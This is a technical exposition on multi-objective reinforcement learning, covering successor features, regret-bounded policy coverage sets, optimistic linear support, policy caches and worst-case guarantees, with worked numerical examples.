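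This equality limits how many skills there can be. The average distribution has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because its probabilities sum to one, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, so |S| skills are enough to determine all the unknowns. Another skill would satisfy the equality only by coincidence, which the theorem rules out by assuming that the vertices aren't concyclic, meaning that there aren't too many of them at the same distance from one point. Under this condition, the algorithm finds at most |S| distinct skills, and extra values of z only produce duplicates. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten skills but up to 1,048,576 vertices. In one of the paper's examples with three states, the algorithm finds only two skills.

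Two fixes also fail. The first is to include actions in the mutual information. This raises the limit to |S| × |A| by the same reasoning, but in a worked example the resulting skills reach only three of the six vertices, the same number as without actions. The second is to train one policy for each state-action pair, with a reward only for that pair. In an example with three states and two actions, none of these policies is optimal for the reward that gives 1 in either of two states.

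These results apply when the skills are used as a fixed set, without further training. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for further training against the worst-case reward, but only for an idealized form of training. Alegre and colleagues replied in 2022 that optimistic linear support does solve the vertex discovery problem, but conceded that it may be impractical when every state is a feature. Any method needs exponential time just to write down an exponential number of policies.

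### Bounding regret by the distance between weights

An agent that accepts some regret can leave out policies. It is easy to prove that a policy trained for one set of weights will do well under similar weights.

Suppose the agent has stored a policy that is optimal for w′, with successor features ψ′, and then receives w, for which ψ* is optimal. By definition, w′·ψ′ is at least w′·ψ*. The stored policy's regret is therefore

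w·ψ* − w·ψ′ ≤ (w·ψ* − w·ψ′) + (w′·ψ′ − w′·ψ*) = (w − w′)·(ψ* − ψ′).

The last expression is at most ‖w − w′‖ × ‖ψ* − ψ′‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If no feature vector is longer than φmax, no ψ is longer than φmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = φmax/(1 − γ). Two such vectors are at most twice that far apart, so

regret ≤ 2φmax/(1 − γ) × ‖w − w′‖.

The set-max policy does at least as well as any stored policy, so its regret satisfies this bound with w′ as the nearest trained weights. Barreto and colleagues prove the same bound for generalized policy improvement, from every state and first action. If the agent's estimates of its stored policies' values are off by up to δ, they add 2δ/(1 − γ) to the bound. They suggest covering the relevant weights with balls centered on trained ones, and storing a new policy only when its weights are farther than some threshold from all the trained ones. Alegre and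 colleagues showed in 2022 that if every w in W is within distance r of trained weights, the regret under generalized policy improvement is at most 2φmax·r/(1 − γ) everywhere in W.

The constant can't be improved in general. Suppose there is one feature, and the agent can set it to either +1 or −1 at every step. A policy trained for the weight 0.01 always chooses +1. If the true weight is −1, the policy's regret is 2/(1 − γ), while the bound gives 2.02/(1 − γ).

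However, using the bound to decide how many policies to store is wasteful. In the five-action example, φmax is 10, and γ can be 0 because each episode lasts one step. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the bound requires a trained weight within 0.005 of every w. The non-negative weights that sum to one form a segment of length √2, and each trained weight covers 0.01 of it, so the agent would have to train for 142 weights. But storing only A, B and C already gives zero regret. Most of the 142 training runs would find one of these three again, because the optimal policy stays the same throughout each cone of weights.

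### Regret as a distance between two shapes

We can avoid this waste by measuring distances between successor features instead of between weights. Let P be the feature polytope, and let Q be the hull of the stored policies' successor features, which is the set of all their mixtures. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set. Since Q lies inside P, their Hausdorff distance H is the distance from Q to the farthest point of P. When W contains all weights of length one, the largest regret of the set-max policy is exactly H.

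To see that regret never exceeds H, let w be any vector of length one, let p be optimal under w, and let q be the point of Q nearest to p. The set-max policy earns at least w·q, because the best member of a set is at least as good as any mixture of its members. Its regret is therefore at most w·(p − q), which is at most the distance from p to q, and so at most H.

To see that regret reaches H, let p be the point of P farthest from Q, let q be its nearest point in Q, and choose w = (p − q)/H. Under this w, no point of Q scores higher than q, by the nearest-point argument used earlier for vertices, but p scores exactly H higher than q.

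In the same example, the hull of the stored set {A, C} is the segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The points of the polytope farthest from it are B = (8, 6), whose nearest point on the segment is (6, 4), and E = (3, 3), whose nearest point is (5, 5). Both are 2√2 ≈ 2.83 away, so the largest regret is 2.83. Adding B alone doesn't reduce it, because E is as far away as before, so both must be added to remove the regret.

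Yang proves a similar result for weights that each lie between −1 and 1, where the relevant distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. In one of Yang's examples, the stored vectors are (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the vertex (1, 3) is left out. The missing vertex is 4 and 2 away from the stored vectors, but only ½ away from their mixture (1.5, 3). The largest regret is therefore ½, at w = (−1, ½), which shows that two policies can together approximate a third that neither is close to.

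### The size of an ε-coverage set

The number of policies needed to keep regret below ε is the number of points needed to approximate a convex shape to within ε. In the 1970s, Dudley, and Bronshteyn and Ivanov, bounded this number for any convex shape inside a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Up to a constant factor that depends on d, ε^(−(d−1)/2) points are enough for their hull to be within ε of the whole shape. The bound applies to policies once every ψ is divided by φmax/(1 − γ), which makes the feature polytope fit inside such a ball. The tolerance ε is then a fraction of the highest value that weights of length one could allow.

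The proof is short. Place points on a sphere of radius 2 so that every point of the sphere is within δ of one of them. For each placed point sᵢ, store a policy whose ψ is the point pᵢ of the polytope nearest to sᵢ. (If pᵢ isn't a vertex, this policy is randomized.) Now take any w of length one, let p be optimal under it, and go from p in the direction w until reaching the sphere at s = p + tw. Since p is at most 1 from the center, t is at least 1. Let sᵢ be the placed point nearest to s, and let x be the distance from p to pᵢ. Then t times the regret of pᵢ equals

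(s − p)·(p − pᵢ) = (s − sᵢ)·(p − pᵢ) + (sᵢ − pᵢ)·(p − pᵢ) − x².

The first term on the right is at most δx. The second can't be positive, because otherwise moving from pᵢ towards p would bring us closer to sᵢ. So the regret is at most δx − x², which never exceeds δ²/4.

A regret of ε therefore allows a spacing of δ = 2√ε. The number of points needed to cover a sphere in d dimensions at spacing δ grows as δ^(−(d−1)), which gives the theorem. The weight-distance bound requires a spacing proportional to ε, so the number of trained weights needed grows as ε^(−(d−1)), roughly the square of the number in the theorem.

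A disc of radius 1 shows the difference. A stored policy at the edge of the disc has a regret of 1 − cos θ under weights that point at an angle θ away from it. For ε = 0.01, θ can be up to 0.1415 radians, so each policy covers an arc of 0.283 radians. The full circle is 6.283 radians, or 22.2 of these arcs, so the agent needs 23 policies. A policy inside the disc would cover a smaller arc, so 23 is the minimum. The weight-distance bound would require 629 trained weights for the same guarantee. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises the number of policies needed only about tenfold, to 223.

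The feature polytope of a finite environment can be close to a disc, though never exactly one. An example is a chain of 500 two-way choices with two features, where the differences gᵢ have equal lengths and evenly spaced directions. Its feature polytope is a regular polygon with 1,000 vertices. Exact coverage takes 1,000 policies, but 23 are still enough for a regret of 0.01 when the polygon is scaled to radius 1. The theorem's bound doesn't depend on the number of states or vertices, so it also applies to the shortest-path environments with superpolynomial coverage sets.

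It does depend heavily on the number of features. For ε = 0.01, the main factor is 10^(d−1), which is 100 for three features and a billion for ten. Yang's chain of d stages shows that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. If the weights are 1 on the features collected at one corner of the cube and −1 on the others, a policy's regret is the sum of the absolute differences between its ψ and that corner. Any two corners are at least 1 apart by this measure, so no policy can be less than ½ from both, and any tolerance below ½ still requires 2^d policies. With 20 stages, the highest possible value is 20, so an agent that accepts a regret of 0.4, or 2% of that value, still needs all 1,048,576 policies.

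Even when a small set exists, finding the smallest one can be hard. The survey discusses this problem for shortest paths with one parameter, where the tolerance is a percentage of the optimal cost instead of a fixed amount. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set less than twice as large as the smallest possible one. A general algorithm by Bazgan and colleagues guarantees a set at most twice as large.

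## How does optimistic linear support find the policies?

In a realistic environment, an agent can't list the vertices of its feature polytope as we did for the five actions. But it can find an optimal policy for any one weight vector, because fixing the weights leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The optimistic linear support algorithm chooses weight vectors one at a time and solves the problem for each. It collects the resulting policies into a coverage set and stops once it has proof that none is missing.

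The idea comes from Cheng's *Algorithms for partially observable Markov decision processes* (1988), which considers agents that can't observe their state and instead hold a belief, a probability for each state. The value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief, just as the value of a policy is linear in w, so the task is to find every plan that is best for some belief. As Brown University's *POMDPs for Dummies* summarizes it, Cheng's linear support algorithm picks a belief, computes the best linear function there, and checks that function at the corners of the region where it seems highest. If another function is higher at a corner, the algorithm adds that one and checks its region too.

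The computation this method needs rises steeply with the number of states, which is usually large in partially observable problems. In multi-objective problems, features take the place of states, and there are often only two or three. *Linear Support for Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs* (2014) applied linear support to teams of agents that choose actions jointly, and Roijers's 2016 thesis, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*, developed the optimistic version into a general framework. Cheng's algorithm checks every corner, which takes little computation in its original setting. Here each check means solving a whole decision problem, so the optimistic version first estimates how much the value at each corner could improve and starts with the corner where the estimate is largest. Alegre and colleagues added successor features in 2022 and called the result SFOLS. Its solver can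 be any reinforcement learning algorithm that returns a policy together with its ψ.

### The search, step by step

Suppose the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the solver always returns an optimal policy. The value w·ψ of each stored policy is a linear function of w. The set-max policy earns the highest of these values, so the graph of its value is a surface of flat pieces that bends upwards wherever the best stored policy changes. A corner weight is a w at a vertex of this surface. With two features, the surface is a chain of straight segments, and the corner weights are the weights where segments meet, plus the two ends of W.

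SFOLS begins with the extreme weights, which each reward only one feature. In the five-action example, the best action is C at w = (0, 1) and A at w = (1, 0). Their values, 10 − 10w₁ and 10w₁, cross at w₁ = 1/2, where both are 5. SFOLS adds this weight, the only new corner weight, to a queue.

A weight's priority in the queue is the most that a new policy could add to the value there. No policy can beat the optimal values that the solver has already found, so every achievable ψ satisfies w′·ψ ≤ v*(w′) for each tested weight w′, where v*(w′) is the optimal value under w′. The optimistic bound at w is the largest w·ψ among all vectors that satisfy these constraints, whether or not a policy achieves them. Computing it is a linear program and requires no interaction with the environment. So far the constraints are ψ₁ ≤ 10 and ψ₂ ≤ 10, so the best vector they allow is (10, 10). Its value at w₁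 = 1/2 is 10, which is 5 more than the best policy found so far achieves there.

The solver returns B, which is worth 7 there. B's value, 6 + 2w₁, crosses C's at w₁ = 1/3 and A's at w₁ = 3/4, and these are the new corner weights. The call also adds the constraint ψ₁ + ψ₂ ≤ 14. The best conceivable vector at w₁ = 1/3 is now (4, 10), and at w₁ = 3/4 it is (10, 4). The solver finds nothing better than the stored policies at either weight, so the queue is empty and the search ends.

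| Call | w₁ | Best stored value | Optimistic bound | Possible gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | – | C |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | A |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | B, worth 7 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 6.67 | 8 | 1.33 | nothing better |
| 5 | 3/4 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1 | nothing better |

Five calls find three policies, compared with the 142 training runs that the weight-distance bound demanded for a regret of 0.1.

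With more features the steps are the same, but finding the new corners takes more computation. When SFOLS adds a policy to the set, it deletes every queued weight at which the new policy's value is higher than the stored value. Each new corner is a weight at which the new policy ties with d − 1 other policies, or with fewer if the weight lies on the boundary of W. SFOLS finds candidate corners by solving a small system of linear equations for each group of d − 1 policies and boundaries involved in the deleted corners.

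The same algorithm handles negative weights if the agent adds the feature −(φ₁ + φ₂). The weights then form a triangle whose vertices give A, C and E. The midpoint of the side between the vertices for A and C gives B. Four more calls confirm the borders between the four cones. The center of the triangle is also a corner weight, but the agent can skip it because the reward there is zero.

The center shows a weakness in SFOLS's pseudocode. When the reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a solver could return D. SFOLS stores any policy whose ψ is not already in its list, so it would keep D even though D adds nothing. The same can happen at any weight with ties. Yang's solver prevents this by breaking ties lexicographically. Among the policies with the highest w·ψ, it picks those with the most of the first feature, then the most of the second, and so on. The vector it returns is the only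 optimum under some weights very close to w, so every coverage set must contain it.

### Why it is enough to check the corners

The search tests only a few of the infinitely many weights, so it has to rule out regret at all the others. Alegre and colleagues rely on Cheng's theorem that the largest regret of the set-max policy over all of W occurs at a corner weight.

The proof starts with the part of W where one stored policy, with successor features ψ, is the best in the set. Finitely many linear inequalities define this part, so it is a polytope, and its vertices are corner weights. The regret there is v*(w) − w·ψ.

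The optimal value v* is convex. If w is a mixture λw′ + (1 − λ)w″, then any policy's value under w is the same mixture of its values under w′ and w″, which is at most λv*(w′) + (1 − λ)v*(w″). The regret v*(w) − w·ψ is also convex, because w·ψ is linear in w. Every w in this part of W is a mixture of the part's vertices, so the regret at w is at most the corresponding average of the regrets at the vertices, and therefore at most the largest of them. This holds for every stored policy's part of W, which proves the theorem.

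With only A and C stored, for example, the regret is 0 at both ends of W and reaches its maximum of 2 at w₁ = 1/2. If the regret is zero at every corner weight, it is zero throughout W, so the set is a coverage set.

The corner weights of the surface include more than the corners of W. In Yang's earlier example, the stored outcomes were (0, 0) and (0, 4), and testing the four corners of the square of weights did not reveal that (1, 2) was missing. The surface for those two outcomes has a crease along w₂ = 0, which meets the edge of the square at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These two points are also corner weights, and testing (1, 0) reveals the missing outcome.

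*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) observes that each vertex of the finished surface is optimal on a compact convex set of weights, and that solving only at the extreme points of these sets finds every vertex. This requires a solver that returns all tied optima. In the five-action example, those weights are w₁ = 0, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, and a solver that returned C, C, A and A respectively would miss B. Optimistic linear support finds B even with a solver that returns a single policy, because it also tests w₁ = 1/2, which is a corner only until B is found.

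### How many solver calls it takes

The number of calls is at most the number of policies in the final set plus the number of corner weights of the final surface. Every call either returns a new policy or confirms that the stored value at some corner weight is optimal. A confirmed point stays on the surface because later policies can't exceed an optimal value. It also stays a corner, because new policies only shrink the region above the surface, and a point that wasn't a mixture of other points in the larger region can't become one in the smaller region. So each confirming call accounts for a different corner of the final surface.

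This also shows that the search ends. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), which describes a successor to SFOLS called GPI-LS, instead argues that the search ends because there are at most as many potential corner weights as vertices of the surface formed by all policies. That bound is too low, since in the five-action example this surface has four vertices but the search tests five weights. The search still ends, because finitely many policies can produce only finitely many corners during the search.

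With two features, n policies meet at n − 1 points, so the search needs at most 2n − 1 calls when n is at least 2. For the ten policies of Deep Sea Treasure, the limit is 19 calls.

A method that learns about the environment only through such calls cannot skip the confirmations. Suppose an agent never tests w₁ = 1/3. A sixth action with features (4, 9.9) would be worth less than C at w₁ = 0, B at w₁ = 1/2, and A at w₁ = 3/4 and 1, so the solver would return the same answers as before. But at w₁ = 1/3 this action would be worth 7.93, and the best stored policy only 6.67. The same argument applies at every corner of the final surface. Because the corner is a vertex, any weighted average of optimal values at other weights lies strictly above it, so an undiscovered policy could be better at the corner without changing the solver's answers at those other weights.

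The amount of computation optimistic linear support needs therefore depends on how many corners a surface can have. For three features, n policies give at most 2n + 1 corner weights, including the three extremes. For d features, the maximum grows roughly as n^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. McMullen's upper bound theorem, which limits how many vertices a polytope can have for a given number of faces, gives the exact maximum. The table shows this maximum for 100 policies.

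| Features d | Largest possible number of corner weights |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 201 |
| 4 | 5,251 |
| 6 | 182,001 |
| 8 | 4,774,976 |
| 10 | 101,158,771 |

In the worst case, the search for an agent with ten features might find all 100 policies early and then need 100 million solver calls to prove that there isn't another. Even when the final surface has few corners, the search has to compute and store the corners of every earlier surface. With ten features, if the deleted corners involve 30 policies and boundaries, adding one new policy means checking 14,307,150 groups of nine.

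Yang proves that deciding whether a menu of first moves loses anything is coNP-complete if the number of features isn't fixed in advance, even with only two first moves to choose from. This means there is no polynomial-time test unless P = NP. With a fixed number of features, the decision takes polynomial time. A menu is harder to test than a list of policies because each first move stands for every route that continues from it.

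Yang's algorithm for finding the smallest lossless menu works much like optimistic linear support. It uses an ordinary planner to find the vertices and faces of the feature polytope, then looks for the smallest set of first moves that covers all the vertices. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph but exponential in the number of polytope vertices.

### Stopping early with a known error

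Most of the calls in a long search find nothing better than the policies the agent already has, and an agent that accepts a little regret can skip many of these calls. If no weight left in the queue has a possible gain above ε, the regret is at most ε at each of these weights and zero at the corner weights already tested. By the corner theorem, the regret is then at most ε throughout W, so the agent has an ε-coverage set and can stop.

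In the example, an agent with a tolerance of 1.5 would stop after the third call, because the remaining gains are 1.33 and 1. The agent can also run without a tolerance until time runs out, then read the guarantee off the top of the queue. *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning* presents the known error bound on every intermediate set as the advantage over earlier methods that also call a single-objective solver repeatedly. The ranking of the corners matters when the search stops early, but it affects only the order of the calls when the search runs to the end.

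The optimistic bound on regret can be much larger than the actual regret. After two calls the agent has A and C, whose largest regret is 2, but the bound is 5. An agent with a tolerance of 2 could stop there, but because the bound is above its tolerance, it makes a third call and ends up with three policies when two would be enough. Early stopping therefore gives a valid ε-coverage set, but not necessarily the smallest one.

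For the disc of radius 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the smallest possible set had 23 policies. If optimistic linear support starts from the four axis directions, each new corner weight lies halfway between two tested directions, so the number of policies doubles from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. The possible gain at every corner is 0.039 with 16 policies and 0.0097 with 32. The search then stops because the gain is below the tolerance. It has used 32 calls, and each found a new policy.

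*Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) also saves calls, by skipping corners that the existing solutions already cover to within the tolerance. To do this, its algorithm rounds each corner weight using a grid and keeps a list of the weights it has investigated. The tolerance is a percentage rather than a fixed amount. If the solver's answers are within a factor α of optimal, the final set is within a factor (1 + ε)α for all weights. *Bounded approximations for linear multi-objective planning under uncertainty* adapts optimistic linear support itself to build ε-optimal sets of plans. Solvers with an unknown error, including most deep reinforcement learning methods, are harder to handle.

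### Deciding whether a new task needs a new policy

SFOLS assumes that the agent can choose which weights to train on. Often it can't, and must decide for each task that arrives whether its stored policies are good enough. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, treat the stored set as a cache and give a test for when to add a new policy.

Suppose the agent has optimal policies for the weights w₁, …, wₙ, and the new weights are a combination α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ in which no αᵢ is negative. (Here the subscripts number the tasks, not the features.) Any policy's value on the new task is the same combination of its values on the old ones. On each old task it earns at most the optimum, so

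v*(w) ≤ α₁v*(w₁) + … + αₙv*(wₙ).

Several combinations may produce the same w, so a linear program finds the one with the lowest upper bound. The best stored policy supplies a lower bound, since successor features immediately give its value on the new task. If the gap between the bounds, divided by the lower bound, exceeds a threshold η, the agent learns a new policy. Otherwise it uses the best stored policy, which achieves at least 1/(1 + η) of the optimal value when values are positive, or about 91% for η = 0.1.

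Suppose an agent has policies A, B and C from training on (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and now receives the weights (1/3, 2/3). These weights are two thirds of (0.5, 0.5) plus one third of (0, 1), so the optimum is at most (2/3) × 7 + (1/3) × 10 = 8. The best stored policy earns 6.67, so the relative gap is 0.2. The agent uses this policy if η = 0.25 but trains a new one if η = 0.1. The new policy earns no more, because the stored one is already optimal for these weights.

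SFOLS computed the same upper bound of 8 for this corner weight. Alegre and colleagues prove that the two methods always give the same bound because their linear programs are duals. SFOLS finds the best vector that the known optimal values allow, while Nemecek and Parr find the combination of known optimal values that gives the tightest limit. With two features, both calculate the height of a straight line between neighboring tested weights, and the optimal value can't rise above that line because it is convex.

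This bound is usually much tighter than the weight-distance bound. For the weights (1/3, 2/3), the nearest trained weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the weight-distance bound on the regret is 4.7, compared with 1.33 here. The weight-distance bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is large when γ is close to 1. The new bound replaces that factor with values the agent has computed. However, it applies only when the new weights are a non-negative combination of old ones. If the old weights are all non-negative, no such combination gives (−1, −1), so the linear program has no solution and the test can't determine whether the agent needs E.

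Nemecek and Parr tried the test in a grid world with 12 objects. The agent began with 12 policies, one for each task that rewarded a single object, and then met 1,573 tasks that were equal mixes of two to five of these. When η was above 0.2, changing it mainly affected the lower bound, the value the cache actually delivers. Below 0.2, changing it mainly affected the upper bound. The extra policies added under a strict threshold therefore did more to prove that the cache was good than to improve it, like the confirming calls in SFOLS.

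A cache that grows this way covers the tasks that come up but may have large gaps elsewhere in W. *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (2013) searches for those gaps. It divides a large environment into regions and prepares policies for a region before the values of the states outside it are known, so those outside values act as the weights. Linear programs, one for each combination of state, action and cached policy, find the outside values at which the cache has the largest Bellman error, a measure of how far its values are from satisfying the one-step condition for optimality. If this error is more than ε, the agent adds a policy for those outside values and searches again. Errors at successive steps can add up, so a Bellman error of ε may still mean a regret of ε/(1 − γ).

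### Reaching every vertex when each state is a feature

Alegre and colleagues claim that SFOLS solves the vertex discovery problem, and in principle it does. When each state has its own feature, restricting the weights to be non-negative excludes no vertices, so a search that runs to the end reaches all of them. Getting the smallest such set of policies also requires the tie-breaking rule described above.

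But d is then the number of states, which can be very large. Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS on Four Room, a 13 × 13 grid with 12 objects to pick up. A state consists of a position and a record of which objects are gone, so there are up to 169 × 2¹² = 692,224 states. SFOLS can handle this environment when the reward depends on three features. With a feature for every state, it would have to solve up to 692,224 tasks, one for each extreme weight, before it tested any new corner weight. Alegre and colleagues suggest that future work might reduce the computation by exploiting this setting's special structure.

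## What does a guarantee against the worst-case reward promise?

Optimistic linear support adds policies until the set's regret is low under every weight vector. An agent could instead aim for a high worst-case value, so that it never earns less than some minimum. This guarantee is much weaker. A single randomized policy can achieve the best possible worst-case value, even in environments where zero regret requires a million policies.

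### Four problems

An agent can commit to one policy before it sees the reward weights, or it can prepare a set of policies and pick one after it sees them. In both cases, an adversary chooses the weights once the policy or the set is fixed. The agent's score can be its value or its regret, which makes four problems. The table gives the best result for each in the five-action example, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

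| What the agent chooses | Score | Best result | Achieved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, before seeing w | Lowest value | 6.67 | 5/6 B and 1/6 C |
| One policy, before seeing w | Highest regret | 3.33 | 5/6 B and 1/6 C |
| A set, picking a member after seeing w | Lowest value | 6.67 | {B, C} |
| A set, picking a member after seeing w | Highest regret | 0 | {A, B, C} |

The mixture in the first two rows has ψ = 5/6 × (8, 6) + 1/6 × (0, 10) = (6.67, 6.67), so it earns 6.67 under every weight vector. Its regret is highest at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the optimum is 10 and the regret is 3.33. No other single policy has a higher worst-case reward or a lower worst-case regret. To improve on either, a policy would need more than 6.67 of both features. That is impossible, because it would then earn more than 6.67 under the weights (1/3, 2/3), where the optimum is 6.67.

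Waiting to see the weights therefore removes all the regret but adds nothing to the worst-case value.

### Why seeing the weights doesn't raise the worst-case value

As before, let Q be the convex hull of the stored policies' successor features. For any w, the best stored policy has the same value as the best mixture in Q, so the worst-case value of the set is the minimum over w of the maximum over q in Q of w·q.

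John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 lets us swap the minimum and the maximum. It applies when both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. If W is such a set, then

min over w of (max over q of w·q) = max over q of (min over w of w·q).

On the right, the agent fixes a mixture q before the adversary picks w. So an agent that sees the reward before choosing a policy from the set gets the same worst-case value as one that commits to the best mixture over the set without seeing the reward.

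In the example, the worst weights for {B, C} are (1/3, 2/3). B and C are both worth 6.67 under these weights, so knowing the weights doesn't help the agent. It would help under other weights, such as (0, 1), where the set earns 10 and the mixture only 6.67, but the worst-case value doesn't reflect this difference.

If the agent stores every policy, the left side of the equation becomes the lowest optimal value over all w. No set can exceed that value, and by the equation a single randomized policy achieves it. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) call this result problematic in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* because they want the worst-case objective to produce many different policies. They suspect the result explains why earlier experiments with that objective found only a few policies that affected the worst case.

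The result depends on the agent being allowed to randomize, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, and on W being convex. The best deterministic action in the example is B, whose worst-case value is 6, so for an agent restricted to deterministic policies, adding C raises the worst-case value by 0.67. If W instead contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would not be convex, and the set {A, C} would earn 10 under either weight, but a policy fixed in advance still couldn't guarantee more than 6.67.

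### The shortest vector in the hull

Now let W be the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length at most one. The worst w for a mixture q points opposite to q, and the mixture then earns −‖q‖. The best mixture is therefore the shortest vector in the hull, and the worst-case value of the set is minus that vector's length.

We can check this without the minimax theorem. Let q be the shortest vector in the hull, and suppose it isn't zero. Under the weights w = −q/‖q‖, no stored policy earns more than −‖q‖, because otherwise moving from q towards that policy would give a shorter vector. So the set's worst-case value is at most −‖q‖. It is also at least −‖q‖, because under any weights the best stored policy earns at least as much as q, which earns at least −‖q‖.

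For {A, B, C}, the shortest vector is (5, 5), halfway between A and C, so the worst-case value is −7.07. Adding E = (3, 3) raises it to −4.24, which is the best possible. E achieves this value without A, B or C. The worst weights are about (−0.71, −0.71), which penalize both features, and E has the lowest feature total.

E does poorly under most other rewards. With weights (1, 0), it earns 3 instead of 10, and its regret reaches 7.62 when the weights point from E towards A or C.

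When every state has its own feature, ψ (scaled by 1 − γ) lists the share of time that the agent spends in each state. These d shares sum to one, so the vector is shortest when every share is 1/d, which gives it a length of 1/√d. From this, Zahavy and colleagues prove that no set of policies has a worst-case value above −1/√d. With 100 states, the limit is −0.1, and the agent reaches it only if some policy or mixture of policies spends equal time in every state.

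### At most d policies, against exponentially many

An agent that prefers to store deterministic policies also needs only a few of them to reach the best worst-case value. Let q be the best mixture over all policies, and let w be the adversary's best choice of weights. By the minimax theorem, q is an optimal point of the feature polytope under w. If w isn't zero, q lies on a face with at most d − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in an m-dimensional polytope is a mixture of at most m + 1 of its vertices. So q is a mixture of at most d vertices, and the set-max policy over the deterministic policies at those vertices does at least as well as q under every choice of weights.

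If the best worst-case value is 0, the adversary's best choice may be w = 0, and the agent may need d + 1 policies. Suppose the agent can set a single feature to +1 or −1, and its weight lies between −1 and 1. Either policy alone can get a reward of −1, but the better of the two always gets at least 0. With non-negative features and weights in the unit ball, d policies are always enough, because a zero feature vector is then a vertex.

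The two guarantees can differ greatly in the environments that needed exponentially large coverage sets. In Yang's chain of 20 collect-or-decline stages, with weights between −1 and 1, zero regret requires 1,048,576 policies. But the policy that always declines achieves the best possible worst-case value on its own. It has ψ = 0, so it earns 0 under every reward, and no set can guarantee more because the optimum is 0 when every weight is negative. When every weight is 1, this policy's regret is 20, the highest possible in this environment.

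The same contrast appears in the variant with non-negative weights, where each of ten stages offers a choice between two new features. Zero regret requires 1,024 policies, but the best worst-case value, which is ½ without discounting, requires only two. One policy always takes the first option and the other always takes the second, so whatever the weights are, at least one of them collects features with at least half of the total weight. If all 20 weights are equal, every policy earns exactly ½, so no set can guarantee more.

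A regret guarantee implies a value guarantee. If a set's regret is at most ε for every w, its value is always within ε of the optimum for that w, so its worst-case value is within ε of the best possible. The converse is false. In the five-action example with non-negative weights, {B, C} has the best possible worst-case value, but its regret is 2 under w = (1, 0), where the missing action A is optimal.

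### Why regret depends on what the agent knows

The minimax argument fails for regret because regret isn't linear in w. Regret equals v*(w) − w·ψ, and the optimal value v* is piecewise linear, bending upwards at the weights where the optimal policy changes.

An adversary can exploit this by drawing the weights at random. Suppose it picks (1, 0) with probability 1/3 and (0, 1) with probability 2/3. An agent that has both A and C and sees the weights before choosing earns 10 every time. An agent that must choose before seeing them earns at most 6.67 on average, because the average weights are (1/3, 2/3), so its expected regret is at least 3.33. When the score is value, this lottery gives the adversary no advantage over openly playing the average weights. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin analyze regret as a zero-sum game of this kind for combinatorial optimization problems, with a player who chooses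 a probability distribution over solutions.

When W is the unit ball, the difference can also be seen geometrically. The committed policy with the best worst-case value is the point of the feature polytope nearest to the origin. By the Hausdorff result applied to a set of one, a committed policy's maximum regret is its distance to the farthest point of the polytope, so the committed policy with the lowest maximum regret is the center of the smallest ball that contains the polytope. In the example this is (5, 5), the coin flip between A and C. Its maximum regret is 7.07, compared with 7.62 for E, but its worst-case value is −7.07, compared with −4.24 for E.

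Efficient algorithms can find the nearest point of a polytope, because this means minimizing a convex function. Finding the farthest point is generally much harder, since it requires maximizing a convex function and each vertex can be a local maximum. The same difference in difficulty appears in the research on single policies.

### Planning against an adversary

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) describes a robot that must cross a building without being seen. An opponent has placed hidden sensors, and each possible placement gives a vector with one cost for each state-action pair. The robot knows which placements are possible but can't detect the sensors, so it must commit to one policy before it learns the costs, and that policy is scored by its value.

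McMahan and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game and show that a linear program solves it. The program is slow for large maps, so they also give a "double oracle" algorithm that starts with a few paths and placements and adds more as needed. In each round, a linear program solves the game restricted to the paths and placements found so far. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the robot's best path against the opponent's current mixture, and a search finds the opponent's best placement against the robot's mixture. The algorithm adds both to the game and stops when neither is new. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells with 92 possible placements, it took 18 seconds, while the direct linear program took almost two and a half hours.

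Both players usually need to randomize. In one laser-tag map, the opponent could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, and its best strategy put almost all the probability on four of these 32 placements.

The opponent's finite list of placements isn't convex, but this doesn't matter for a robot that commits first. A fixed policy's value is linear in the costs, so its worst case over all mixtures of the placements occurs at one of the placements. The lack of convexity would matter for a robot that learned the placement before choosing a path.

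### Apprenticeship learning

In apprenticeship learning, the agent watches an expert and never learns the reward. Abbeel and Ng, whose 2004 paper introduced the mixed policies used here, assume that the reward is linear in known features. Their agent estimates the expert's successor features ψ_E and looks for a policy whose successor features ψ maximize the lowest value of w·(ψ − ψ_E) over all w in the unit ball. By the same argument as before, this lowest value is minus the distance between ψ and ψ_E, so the agent should match the expert's successor features as closely as it can. An agent that matches them exactly earns what the expert earns under every linear reward.

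The strength of this guarantee depends on how well the expert performs. If the expert chooses D = (4, 7), the agent copies D, and under (1, 0) both earn 4, while an optimal policy earns 10.

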